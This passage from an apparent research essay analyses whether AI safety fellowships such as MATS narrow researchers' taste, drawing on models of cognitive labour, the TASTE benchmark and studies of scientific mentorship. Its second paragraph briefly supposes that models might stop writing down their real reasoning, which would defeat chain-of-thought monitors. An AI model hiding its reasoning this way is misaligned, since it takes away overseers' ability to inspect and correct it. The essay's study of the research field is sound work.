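| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Assumption | Chance that at least one approach works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | Everyone works on A | 59% |
| 25 | 15 | The approaches are independent | 66% |
| 25 | 15 | B can work only if A can | 57% |
| 20 | 20 | B needs at least 20 people | 65% |
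| 10 | 30 | B needs at least 30 people | 57% |

Supporting several approaches offers little protection if they would all fail for the same reason. Two methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning would both fail if models stopped writing down their real reasoning, so a program that supported both would be less varied than its list of projects suggested. Kitcher made the opposite assumption, that at most one method can succeed. Under that assumption, the split of 25 and 15 gives an 80% chance that one of them does.

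If B needs at least 20 people, dividing the researchers equally is still worthwhile, but nobody gains by moving to B alone. Kitcher's solution was to let laboratory directors take their whole group with them. A mentor with a stream of fellows can do the same. So mentors' control over topics, which the argument treats as a cause of narrowing, can help a new approach get started, provided some mentors want to start one.

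Kitcher also showed that the desire for credit can spread researchers across approaches. Suppose the researchers on a successful approach each have an equal chance of getting the credit. With all 40 on A, each has about a 1.5% chance of getting it, while someone who moved to B alone would have a 3% chance. Researchers who cared only about credit would keep moving until about 30 were on A and 10 on B. That split gives a 66% chance of success, almost as good as the best split.

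This incentive may be weaker for fellows. A fellow's immediate reward is a job, and employers told MATS that they mostly hire for work they already plan to do. If employers keep adding staff to A, a newcomer's chance of a job there may not fall as A becomes crowded. Funding for unpopular approaches, or prizes for results that surprise the field, could restore some of the incentive.

The model also assumes that everyone knows each approach's chances, which Kitcher called an idealization. In alignment, people disagree about those chances, and this disagreement creates some variety. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a description of the philosopher Michael Weisberg's work, proposes a different kind of model, in which scientists explore a landscape of possible approaches and learn how good each one is only by trying it.

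### How a close community can settle too early

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, simulated scientists choosing between a familiar method, which works half the time, and a new one that might be slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, each scientist uses the method they think is better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of their contacts.

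Suppose the new method is better but gives a series of poor results by chance. If everyone sees those results, everyone may drop the method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would show the mistake. If only a few people see them, others keep testing it. Zollman found that communities with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better method.

Variety helps only for a time, because a community eventually has to settle on the better method. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that stubborn scientists could also keep a community from agreeing too early. But when scientists were both stubborn and poorly connected, they failed to agree on the better method. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, a review in a psychology journal, argues that many ways of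 improving group decisions work by keeping different solutions under consideration for longer.

MATS fellows work in shared offices, meet mentors weekly and present to the same local researchers, so Zollman's result could apply to them. But the result holds only under narrow conditions. In the original simulations, the better method succeeded 50.1% of the time and the familiar one 50%. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor repeated the simulations in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) with larger differences, more scientists and more data per round. Fewer connections helped only when there were few scientists, little data and a small difference between the methods, and otherwise slowed the scientists down.

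The best-known historical example is also doubtful. Zollman suggested that a 1954 study by Eddy Palmer, which found no bacteria in the stomach, was so widely read that doctors gave up too early on the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, examined publications from the decade before Palmer's study and concluded that researchers had already largely abandoned the idea. They doubted that other clear historical examples would be easy to find.

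AI safety may meet some of the conditions. Researchers can't yet observe which methods would control a much more capable AI, so the evidence is weak, and only a few dozen people may work on a particular question. The interpretability researchers who moved away from sparse autoencoders after disappointing results may have been making this mistake, or they may have been right. If they were wrong, less is lost because Lee Sharkey is still trying to reverse-engineer models. Encouraging a few people like him would preserve variety without keeping results from anyone.

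### Whether MATS steers fellows toward frontier labs

A dispute about MATS's influence on careers began when Rocket and colleagues published their account of the winter 2023-24 cohort on May 11, 2024. In a career survey, fellows had shown the most interest in Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Akash, a commenter who worked in AI policy, doubted that most fellows could do the most good there and asked whether the result reflected MATS's culture. Akash suggested government AI safety institutes, the evaluation organization METR and new organizations as alternatives.

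Kidd replied that most of these fellows worked on subjects whose leading teams were at the companies. Kidd also pointed out that the survey question was about which employers should attend a career fair, so the answers showed little about how many fellows wanted to start something new.

Nanda, who acknowledged a bias as a Google DeepMind employee, gave the fullest defense. Interpretability was the cohort's largest subject, and most of the main teams were at the three companies. Research on overseeing models often needs a lot of computing power and access to the most capable models. Nanda also thought the companies were good places to learn engineering, and that whoever builds very powerful AI should have an excellent alignment team.

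This explains why an interpretability fellow would want to join a company, but not why so many fellows worked on interpretability. Akash responded that MATS chooses both the mentors and the fellows, so it can't treat their interests as something outside its influence. Akash also suspected that the influence went both ways, and that some people chose a subject because they wanted to work at a company that studied it.

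MATS had tried to find mentors in other fields. According to Kidd, it approached seven governance researchers for summer 2023, and only one was interested. It then contacted 25 for the following year's cohorts and heard from seven more. A shortage of mentors therefore limited MATS in 2024, but less so by that winter, when it turned down more than half of the applicants to mentor governance and strategy research.

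When the same discussion turned to fellows' motives, MATS said mentors had given fellows a median rating of 8 out of 10 for commitment to reducing AI risk. Another commenter objected that many of those mentors had themselves chosen to work at the companies or closely with them. MATS replied that mentors at frontier labs had given lower ratings, an average of 7.3 compared with 8.0 from other mentors. Of the fellows rated 5 or lower, 63% had a mentor at a frontier lab, compared with 27% of those rated 6 or higher.

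MATS thought these mentors were probably both stricter and working with less committed fellows. The commenter thought the second explanation was much more likely. The figures don't distinguish between the two explanations, but they are evidence against the idea that company mentors rated their own fellows generously.

### Whether the programs favor tractable problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), alignment theorist John Wentworth argued more broadly that most of the field works on easy problems instead of the ones that matter most. He compared researchers to a man who drops his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

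In Wentworth's example, two newcomers join MATS or a similar program. Alice studies how to learn what a model really knows when the available evidence could be misleading. After a few months she realizes that she is making no progress and moves to another field. Bob works on having models debate each other. He gets modest but visible results, so he continues and funders support him. When this happens with many people, the field fills with researchers like Bob, even if nobody set out to favor easy problems.

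Wentworth described a similar process at AI companies. The head of a company hears one expert argue that alignment is too hard to solve while racing to build powerful AI, and another whose views seem to allow the race. The company adopts a version of the second expert's views. Fellows who learn alignment there would then start from assumptions that the company found convenient.

The story about Alice and Bob is plausible because fellows have only about three months to produce something they can present. A newcomer with a physics background commented on the post that applying to MATS was the only obvious step, but feared ending up on the kind of work Wentworth criticized.

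But a problem that people can make progress on can still be important. In the discussion of *The Field of AI Alignment*, the AI researcher Leo Gao compared alignment to the early study of language models. Those models turned out to be a step toward much more capable AI, though critics had dismissed them as shallow imitations of language. Gao thought interpretability might also lead to something important, or might be a dead end. Wentworth largely agreed, and said that with about ten times as much time, interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems.

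Other commenters defended Bob's choice more directly. One argued that theoretical objections to debate didn't rule it out, and that Wentworth was giving up at the first serious difficulty. Another argued that people who reason for a long time without testing their ideas tend to go wrong, so problems that offer feedback are preferable. A later reviewer of the post called much of what Wentworth criticized "correct prioritization by tractability" and thought the post mostly showed that Wentworth's taste differed from the average researcher's.

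Wentworth assumed that the field was working on the wrong problems, so the post offers a possible explanation for this but doesn't establish that it has happened. Programs could still reduce the risk by judging some projects on what the fellow learned about a hard problem. Alice's discovery that an approach doesn't work would then count as a result.

Wentworth's solution was to recruit people with about the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist and let them form a mostly separate community. This would protect a different research taste, but members would have less contact with people who could point out their mistakes.

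### Whether the field is too insular

In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer in December 2025, Celia Ford criticized the field for building its own training programs, funders and forums outside universities. Researchers and funders often share offices, friends and partners in a few cities. Ford argued that people in such a community can mistake groupthink for truth, and that a few ideas can dominate.

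Her main example was mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. University researchers who study language processing complained that newcomers rediscovered existing methods because they paid little attention to earlier academic work. The academics Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe had joked in 2024 about why their colleagues were joining in: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

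The complaint about rediscovered methods is more serious for training programs than the one about social ties. If a mentor doesn't know the older work, the mentor's fellows probably won't learn it either, and the audience at their final presentation may not notice. Inviting reviewers from outside AI safety would be an easy way to find out how often this happens.

The article also gave arguments for insularity, mostly about speed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is too slow in AI. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said it was much easier to take on people he already knew than to check strangers. Researchers can also get detailed criticism of an idea on the field's forums within days.

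Transformer noted that Google DeepMind had pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work that same week. An influential team in a close community had publicly changed its mind, which is evidence against the strongest version of the groupthink charge, but others might follow the team just as readily in its new direction. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of both MATS and the article's publisher, so it does support some criticism of the field.

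### Whether the programs train too many researchers

Christopher Clay, who traced participants through nine fellowships, argued in 2025 that the programs narrow the field in another way, by training almost everyone to be a researcher. Clay counted over 20 full-time fellowships and knew of only three for people who didn't want to do research, each of which accepted at most 2% of applicants. Yet in a survey Clay cited, 25 leaders in effective altruism most wanted people with skills in leadership, policy and media.

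According to Clay, the field fills management and advocacy jobs with people it first chose for their research ability. Someone who just misses a research fellowship might have been a much better advocate, but may conclude there is no place for them. Clay also thought employers would see a former MATS fellow as more committed than an experienced manager from a technology company, even if the manager had made real sacrifices to change careers.

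A reader with long experience of hiring disagreed about managers. They said they could teach a researcher to manage people but couldn't give a manager enough technical understanding to set priorities, so they would rather hire a former fellow. A former civil servant reported the same experience. This is a good reply when the job involves directing research, but it applies less to press work, fundraising or running an office.

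Clay had spent about 30 hours on the subject and described parts of the argument as uncertain. MATS has since added a track for people who want to found or run organizations, which addresses part of the complaint. But if research fellowships remain the usual way into the field, the managers and grantmakers who help decide which new approaches get funded may share the researchers' taste.

### The case for shared taste

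Some agreement between mentors and fellows is useful. A fellow who shares a mentor's interests can rely on the mentor's judgment about which experiments are worthwhile and learn from the mentor's past mistakes. The mentor can give much less of this help on a subject they don't know, which is why Sharkey warned applicants about projects on singular learning theory.

People who work on similar questions can also criticize each other's work better. The studies of sparse autoencoders were persuasive because researchers agreed to judge the new method by whether it could beat a simple alternative. If each group had used its own measure of success, the disappointing results would have been much easier to dismiss. Researchers can share such standards while disagreeing about which methods will meet them.

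Another advantage is that a fellow whose interests match a company's is more likely to be hired there and get to study models and training methods that outsiders can't see. Two conventional researchers inside the company might learn more about such a model than ten outsiders with original ideas.

These benefits can change the answer in the earlier example. Suppose each researcher on A still has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding if A can work, because they have good mentors and tools, but each researcher on B has only a one-in-fifty chance if B can work, because nobody can teach them. With 25 people on A and 15 on B, the chance that at least one approach works is 59%, the same as if all 40 had worked on A. Moving 15 newcomers to a neglected approach would achieve almost nothing unless the program also found someone to mentor them.

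## What has been measured about research taste and mentors' influence

The argument that programs narrow research taste depends on how much people in the field already agree about which projects are good, and on whether newcomers move toward their mentors' views. Tests of research taste give some evidence about agreement. The best evidence about mentors' influence comes from students in other sciences.

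### How often safety researchers agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Baig was a fellow at Anthropic, where Joren and Benton work. Experienced researchers supplied the right answers, so the study also shows how often they agreed with one another.

The study started from 93 proposals that full-time researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for Anthropic's fellows in late 2025 and early 2026. The proposals covered AI control, model organisms and scalable oversight. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that could have led to these proposals, and the team settled on 45. The model then wrote many new proposals for each question, and several rounds of filtering left three per question, 135 in total.

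One filter favored proposals that resembled the human-written ones, so the raters saw a fairly narrow range of safety research. The results provide little evidence about whether the raters would agree on interpretability or theory.

Baig and colleagues recruited ten raters with six months to four years of AI safety experience through MATS and Constellation. They told the raters to grade each idea as a mentor would when choosing projects for Anthropic's next fellows. On the five-point scale, 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, 3 an idea that a MATS or Anthropic fellow might have, and 5 a mentor-level idea. They also asked for preferences that an experienced researcher in the area would agree with, so raters were partly predicting other people's opinions.

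Four raters scored the proposals for each question, taking about 90 minutes for 15 proposals, and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements for about an hour per 15 proposals, and each rater revised their own scores. To measure agreement, the team compared each rater's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had taken no part in that rater's discussion.

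| Judgments included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Before discussion, any confidence | 53% |
| Before discussion, strong confidence | 59% |
| After discussion, any confidence | 49% |
| After discussion, strong confidence | 68% |
| After discussion, strong confidence, scores at least two points apart | 83% |
| Final test of 92 pairs | 77% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The first five rows compare proposals for the same question, while most pairs in the final test are proposals for different questions.

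Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. It seemed to help only when raters were strongly confident afterward, and even that rise, from 59% to 68%, could be due to chance because each figure covers only about 70 comparisons.

The 77% is high because Baig and colleagues wanted a test with clear answers. They kept only pairs where a rater was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Only 135 of about 8,500 comparisons between different questions met both conditions. Raters are more likely to agree on pairs like these, so the 77% doesn't measure how alike safety researchers' taste is in general.

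The final answers also depend on very few people. One rater's preferences decided 38 of the 92 pairs, and three raters' preferences decided 79. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, and without those proposals the estimated agreement falls to about 70%.

The 53% is more relevant to the worry about narrowing. Ten people from two closely connected communities, all trying to judge as the same kind of mentor, agreed barely more often than chance. That looks like evidence against a uniform taste. But they had only about six minutes per proposal, and hurried judgments are unreliable. Suppose all ten had exactly the same taste, but each person's quick judgment matched it only 62% of the time. Two of them would agree when both were right or both were wrong:

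0.62² + 0.38² ≈ 53%

Raters with identical taste but a lot of error in their ratings would therefore produce the same result as raters who really disagreed. To tell these cases apart, the team would have to ask raters to judge some proposals twice and measure how often each rater's two judgments agreed.

Recordings of the discussions give some idea of the mixture. Baig and colleagues had a language model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

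| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about how a technique or a future model would behave | 23% |
| Different views of importance, tractability or novelty, or of how to weigh them | 21% |
| One rater misread the proposal | 17% |
| One rater didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both raters found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
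| Other | 19% |

The first two causes, 44% of the total, look like differences in taste. In one discussion, one rater favored checking whether jailbreak methods leave detectable traces in a model, because it was a simple first step. The other thought that idea lacked novelty and preferred a different one. Neither changed their preference after hearing the other's reasons.

The study also bears on John Wentworth's claim that the field favors easy problems. Baig and colleagues asked several models which proposal in each pair was more novel and which a team of two could more easily finish. The raters tended to prefer the proposals the models labeled more novel and harder to finish. This is only weak evidence against his claim, because the raters didn't have to carry out the projects they chose.

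In December 2025, the team had also entered two model-written proposals in the first round of selection for projects to pitch to Anthropic's January 2026 fellows. Nobody choosing among the proposals noticed that a model had written these two. One ranked 37th out of 74, and the other ranked last. The trial is too small to show much about models, but it does show that senior researchers use their taste to rule out some ideas before Anthropic's fellows hear any pitches.

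When the models themselves judged the 92 pairs, Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, at 60%, and the others ranged from 41% to 59%.

### What a high score for taste means

A test of taste needs an answer key that records which ideas are considered better. Nobody yet knows which proposals would do the most to make advanced AI safe, so test designers have to use substitutes. In TASTE, the key for each pair is one researcher's confident opinion. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and uses the reviewers' soundness scores as the key. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan, Yilin and yix (2025) used how quickly a paper gathers citations, though they suspected that this measure was flawed. A careful but dull project could score well on soundness and badly on citations.

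A high score on a test of research taste shows that someone agrees with the answer key. When the key comes from established researchers, a person who recognizes a good idea before they do will lose points. If geophysicists had written such a test in 1930, Alexander du Toit would probably have done badly on it for taking continental drift seriously.

MATS used a test of research taste in summer 2026, when many of its experimental streams asked applicants to take one. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares the results of 393 people with the streams' choices:

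| Result on the test | People | Share that streams ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI tools | 24 | 12% |

The taste test predicted whom a stream would rank with an AUC of 0.63. The composite score, which MATS used to decide who reached the streams, did about as well among the same people, at 0.62. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so the taste test seems to measure something mentors want that the composite doesn't.

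The AUC probably slightly understates how good the test is, because MATS included the 24 flagged applicants, who averaged almost the same score as the top group but were rarely ranked by streams. But the author thinks streams deliberately disregarded those high scores, which suggests that mentors could see the results. If mentors used the test to decide whom to rank, it would predict their rankings even if it measured nothing useful.

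Even without that problem, the test would only predict mentors' choices. If all the mentors undervalued some kind of research, applicants who undervalued it too would get higher scores and more offers. To find out whether high scorers have good taste, MATS would have to follow their projects for several years and ask people outside the streams how much the results mattered. That study would have the same selection problem as the comparison of coding scores with mentors' ratings.

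For the argument that mentors reproduce their own taste, the test is mainly further evidence that some of the agreement comes from selection.

### Students and mentors in other sciences

Doctoral students also learn from mentors who have their own research agendas. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, studied 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, math and physics, using almost 1.2 million papers from 1960 to 2017.

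Talented students tend to find talented mentors, which makes it hard to tell what the mentor added. Ma and colleagues therefore compared mentors who would later win a scientific prize with mentors who hadn't won one but had similar records at the time. They matched the mentors on 11 attributes, including citations, number of students and the rank of their university. The two groups' students also got first jobs at similarly ranked universities, which suggests that they were about equally promising.

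After further adjustments, students of future prizewinners were 2.1 times as likely to win a prize. Students also did better if they moved away from their mentor's topics. Each 0.1 increase in the measure of topic difference went with about 20% higher odds of winning a prize.

Students who wrote a larger share of their papers with their mentor were less likely to win a prize. In their text, Ma and colleagues report that a ten-percentage-point increase in this share goes with 14% lower odds of winning, but in their table the figure is about 24%.

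These differences took a long time to appear. For about ten years after graduating, the future prizewinners' students had weaker records than the other students, averaging 28 citations a year compared with 37, before overtaking them. Anyone who compared the groups after two years would have concluded that the other mentors were better.

Leaving a mentor's topics may not have caused the students' success, because a scientist with original ideas is more likely both to leave and to win prizes. Prizes also reward people who are known for a subject of their own, and someone who improved a mentor's method might contribute just as much without getting the credit.

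Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, reported a result that at first looks like the opposite. They studied 18,856 groups of three in the life sciences, mostly neuroscience, each made up of a trainee, their doctoral supervisor and their postdoctoral supervisor. They counted a trainee as having continued in academia if the trainee later trained at least one person. 60% of trainees never did.

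To compare topics, Liénard and colleagues turned the words in each researcher's abstracts into a list of 400 numbers and measured how closely the lists matched. They left out papers the trainee and mentor wrote together, which would have made any pair look alike, and used only papers from before the training ended.

Trainees were more likely to continue in academia if their work was closer to that of both mentors, and also if the two mentors' work differed. Trainees did best when they learned from two dissimilar mentors and combined their ideas.

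However, the mentors' records of training people mattered more than topics. In the final model, which used the 2,109 groups with enough data, the trainee's odds of continuing rose by 8.9% for each additional person per decade that the postdoctoral mentor had trained. In an earlier comparison of all the factors, the two mentors' training records contributed 1.76 and 1.30 to how well the model fit the data, compared with 0.37 for the similarity between the mentors and 0.16 for the trainee's similarity to the postdoctoral mentor.

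The two studies are compatible because they measure different stages. Liénard and colleagues looked at what trainees wrote early on and whether they got an independent position, while Ma and colleagues looked at whole careers and at honors that few scientists receive. Trainees may benefit from staying close to a mentor when starting out and moving away later.

Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Exaptation*, support this explanation using about 500,000 mentorship records from chemistry, neuroscience and physics. For each mentor and student, they linked papers that later researchers had cited together and treated each cluster of linked papers as a topic. A student who shared three topics with the mentor and had one new topic scored 1/4 for novelty.

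The students in the top fifth by citations were more likely to combine their mentor's topics with new ones. They were less likely to work only on the mentor's topics, and slightly less likely to abandon them all. They also tended to take up topics that the mentor had worked on less. Impact was highest among students who moved a moderate distance from their mentor's topics. As in the study by Ma and colleagues, students who wrote many papers with their mentor tended to have lower impact, while those who worked with the mentor's former collaborators tended to have higher impact.

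Having mentors from different specialties can also be risky. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied over 95,000 scientists in math and related parts of physics and chemistry. Those with more than one doctoral supervisor went on to supervise more students. But when the supervisors came from different specialties, their students were more likely to train many people and also more likely to train nobody.

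### Why a fellowship may be different

Doctoral students usually have years to learn a mentor's methods and then find a subject of their own, while MATS fellows have about three months unless they get an extension. The shorter time could weaken a mentor's influence on how fellows think. It could also strengthen that influence, because fellows have less time to develop an independent idea and may need the mentor's recommendation almost immediately.

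Universities and AI companies also reward different things. A scientist who runs a university laboratory needs a recognizable agenda, which gives students a reason to leave their mentor's topics. A fellow who joins an AI company's safety team may need to work on the team's agenda, and could do so very well for years without becoming independent in the sense these studies measure.

Many fellows have already had another mentor. For someone with a doctorate in physics, a fellowship is closer to postdoctoral training, and the findings of Liénard and colleagues suggest that combining physics with the fellowship's subject could be an advantage. The same may be true of people who do two fellowships under mentors with different approaches. They probably gain less from a second mentor who resembles the first.

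### Measuring whether fellows become more like their mentors

None of these studies covers AI safety fellows, but MATS could use similar methods because it has records of who mentored whom and which applicants didn't get in. A study could measure how similar each person's work was to a mentor's earlier papers, once when they applied and again three years later. It should leave out papers the two wrote together, as Liénard and colleagues did.

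The comparison group could be applicants whom the same mentors ranked but who received no offer. An invented example shows how this would separate selection from influence, with 0 meaning no similarity and 1 meaning identical topics:

| Group | Similarity when they applied | Similarity three years later |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.25 | Not needed |
| Ranked by the mentor, no offer | 0.40 | 0.48 |
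| Fellows | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The mentor chose people who were already 0.15 closer than the average applicant. The fellows then moved another 0.15 closer, but rejected applicants also moved 0.08 closer, perhaps because the whole field was moving toward the mentor's topic. The program accounts for the remaining 0.07. Measuring only the fellows would have made the mentor's effect look like 0.15.

The study could still understate the effect, because rejected applicants may join another program with a similar mentor. For applicants without papers, the first measurement would have to use other writing, such as a research proposal. Fellows who join AI companies may publish less of their work, so the study might miss those whose topics changed most.

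The study would also need to validate its measures. According to The Scientist's *Paper Recommends Women Avoid Female Mentors, Drawing Outrage*, researchers retracted a study of 3 million mentor-student pairs after reviewers raised problems with how it had validated its key measures. That study inferred mentorship from coauthorship between junior and senior researchers, which MATS wouldn't need to do.

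Research topics are also an imperfect guide to taste. Neel Nanda and Lee Sharkey, for example, both work on interpretability but disagree about whether to pursue complete reverse-engineering. A program could measure taste more directly by having mentors and fellows privately choose the better proposal in each of the same pairs at the start and end of the fellowship and a year later. If mentors influence taste, fellows' choices should move closer to their own mentor's than to other mentors'.

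Measuring whether fellows come to agree more with their mentors would take many judgments, because quick opinions about proposals are unreliable. If fellows agreed with their mentor on 53% of pairs at the start, a study would need about 1,600 judgments at each stage to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 58%. A cohort of 100 fellows could provide that by judging 16 pairs each per stage, though the study would need more if a few mentors or proposals dominated the results.

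Fellows could become more like their own mentors without the field becoming narrower. If 50 mentors have 50 different approaches, the fellows who copy them will vary too. The study should therefore also measure how similar fellows are across streams, and whether that similarity grows from one cohort to the next.
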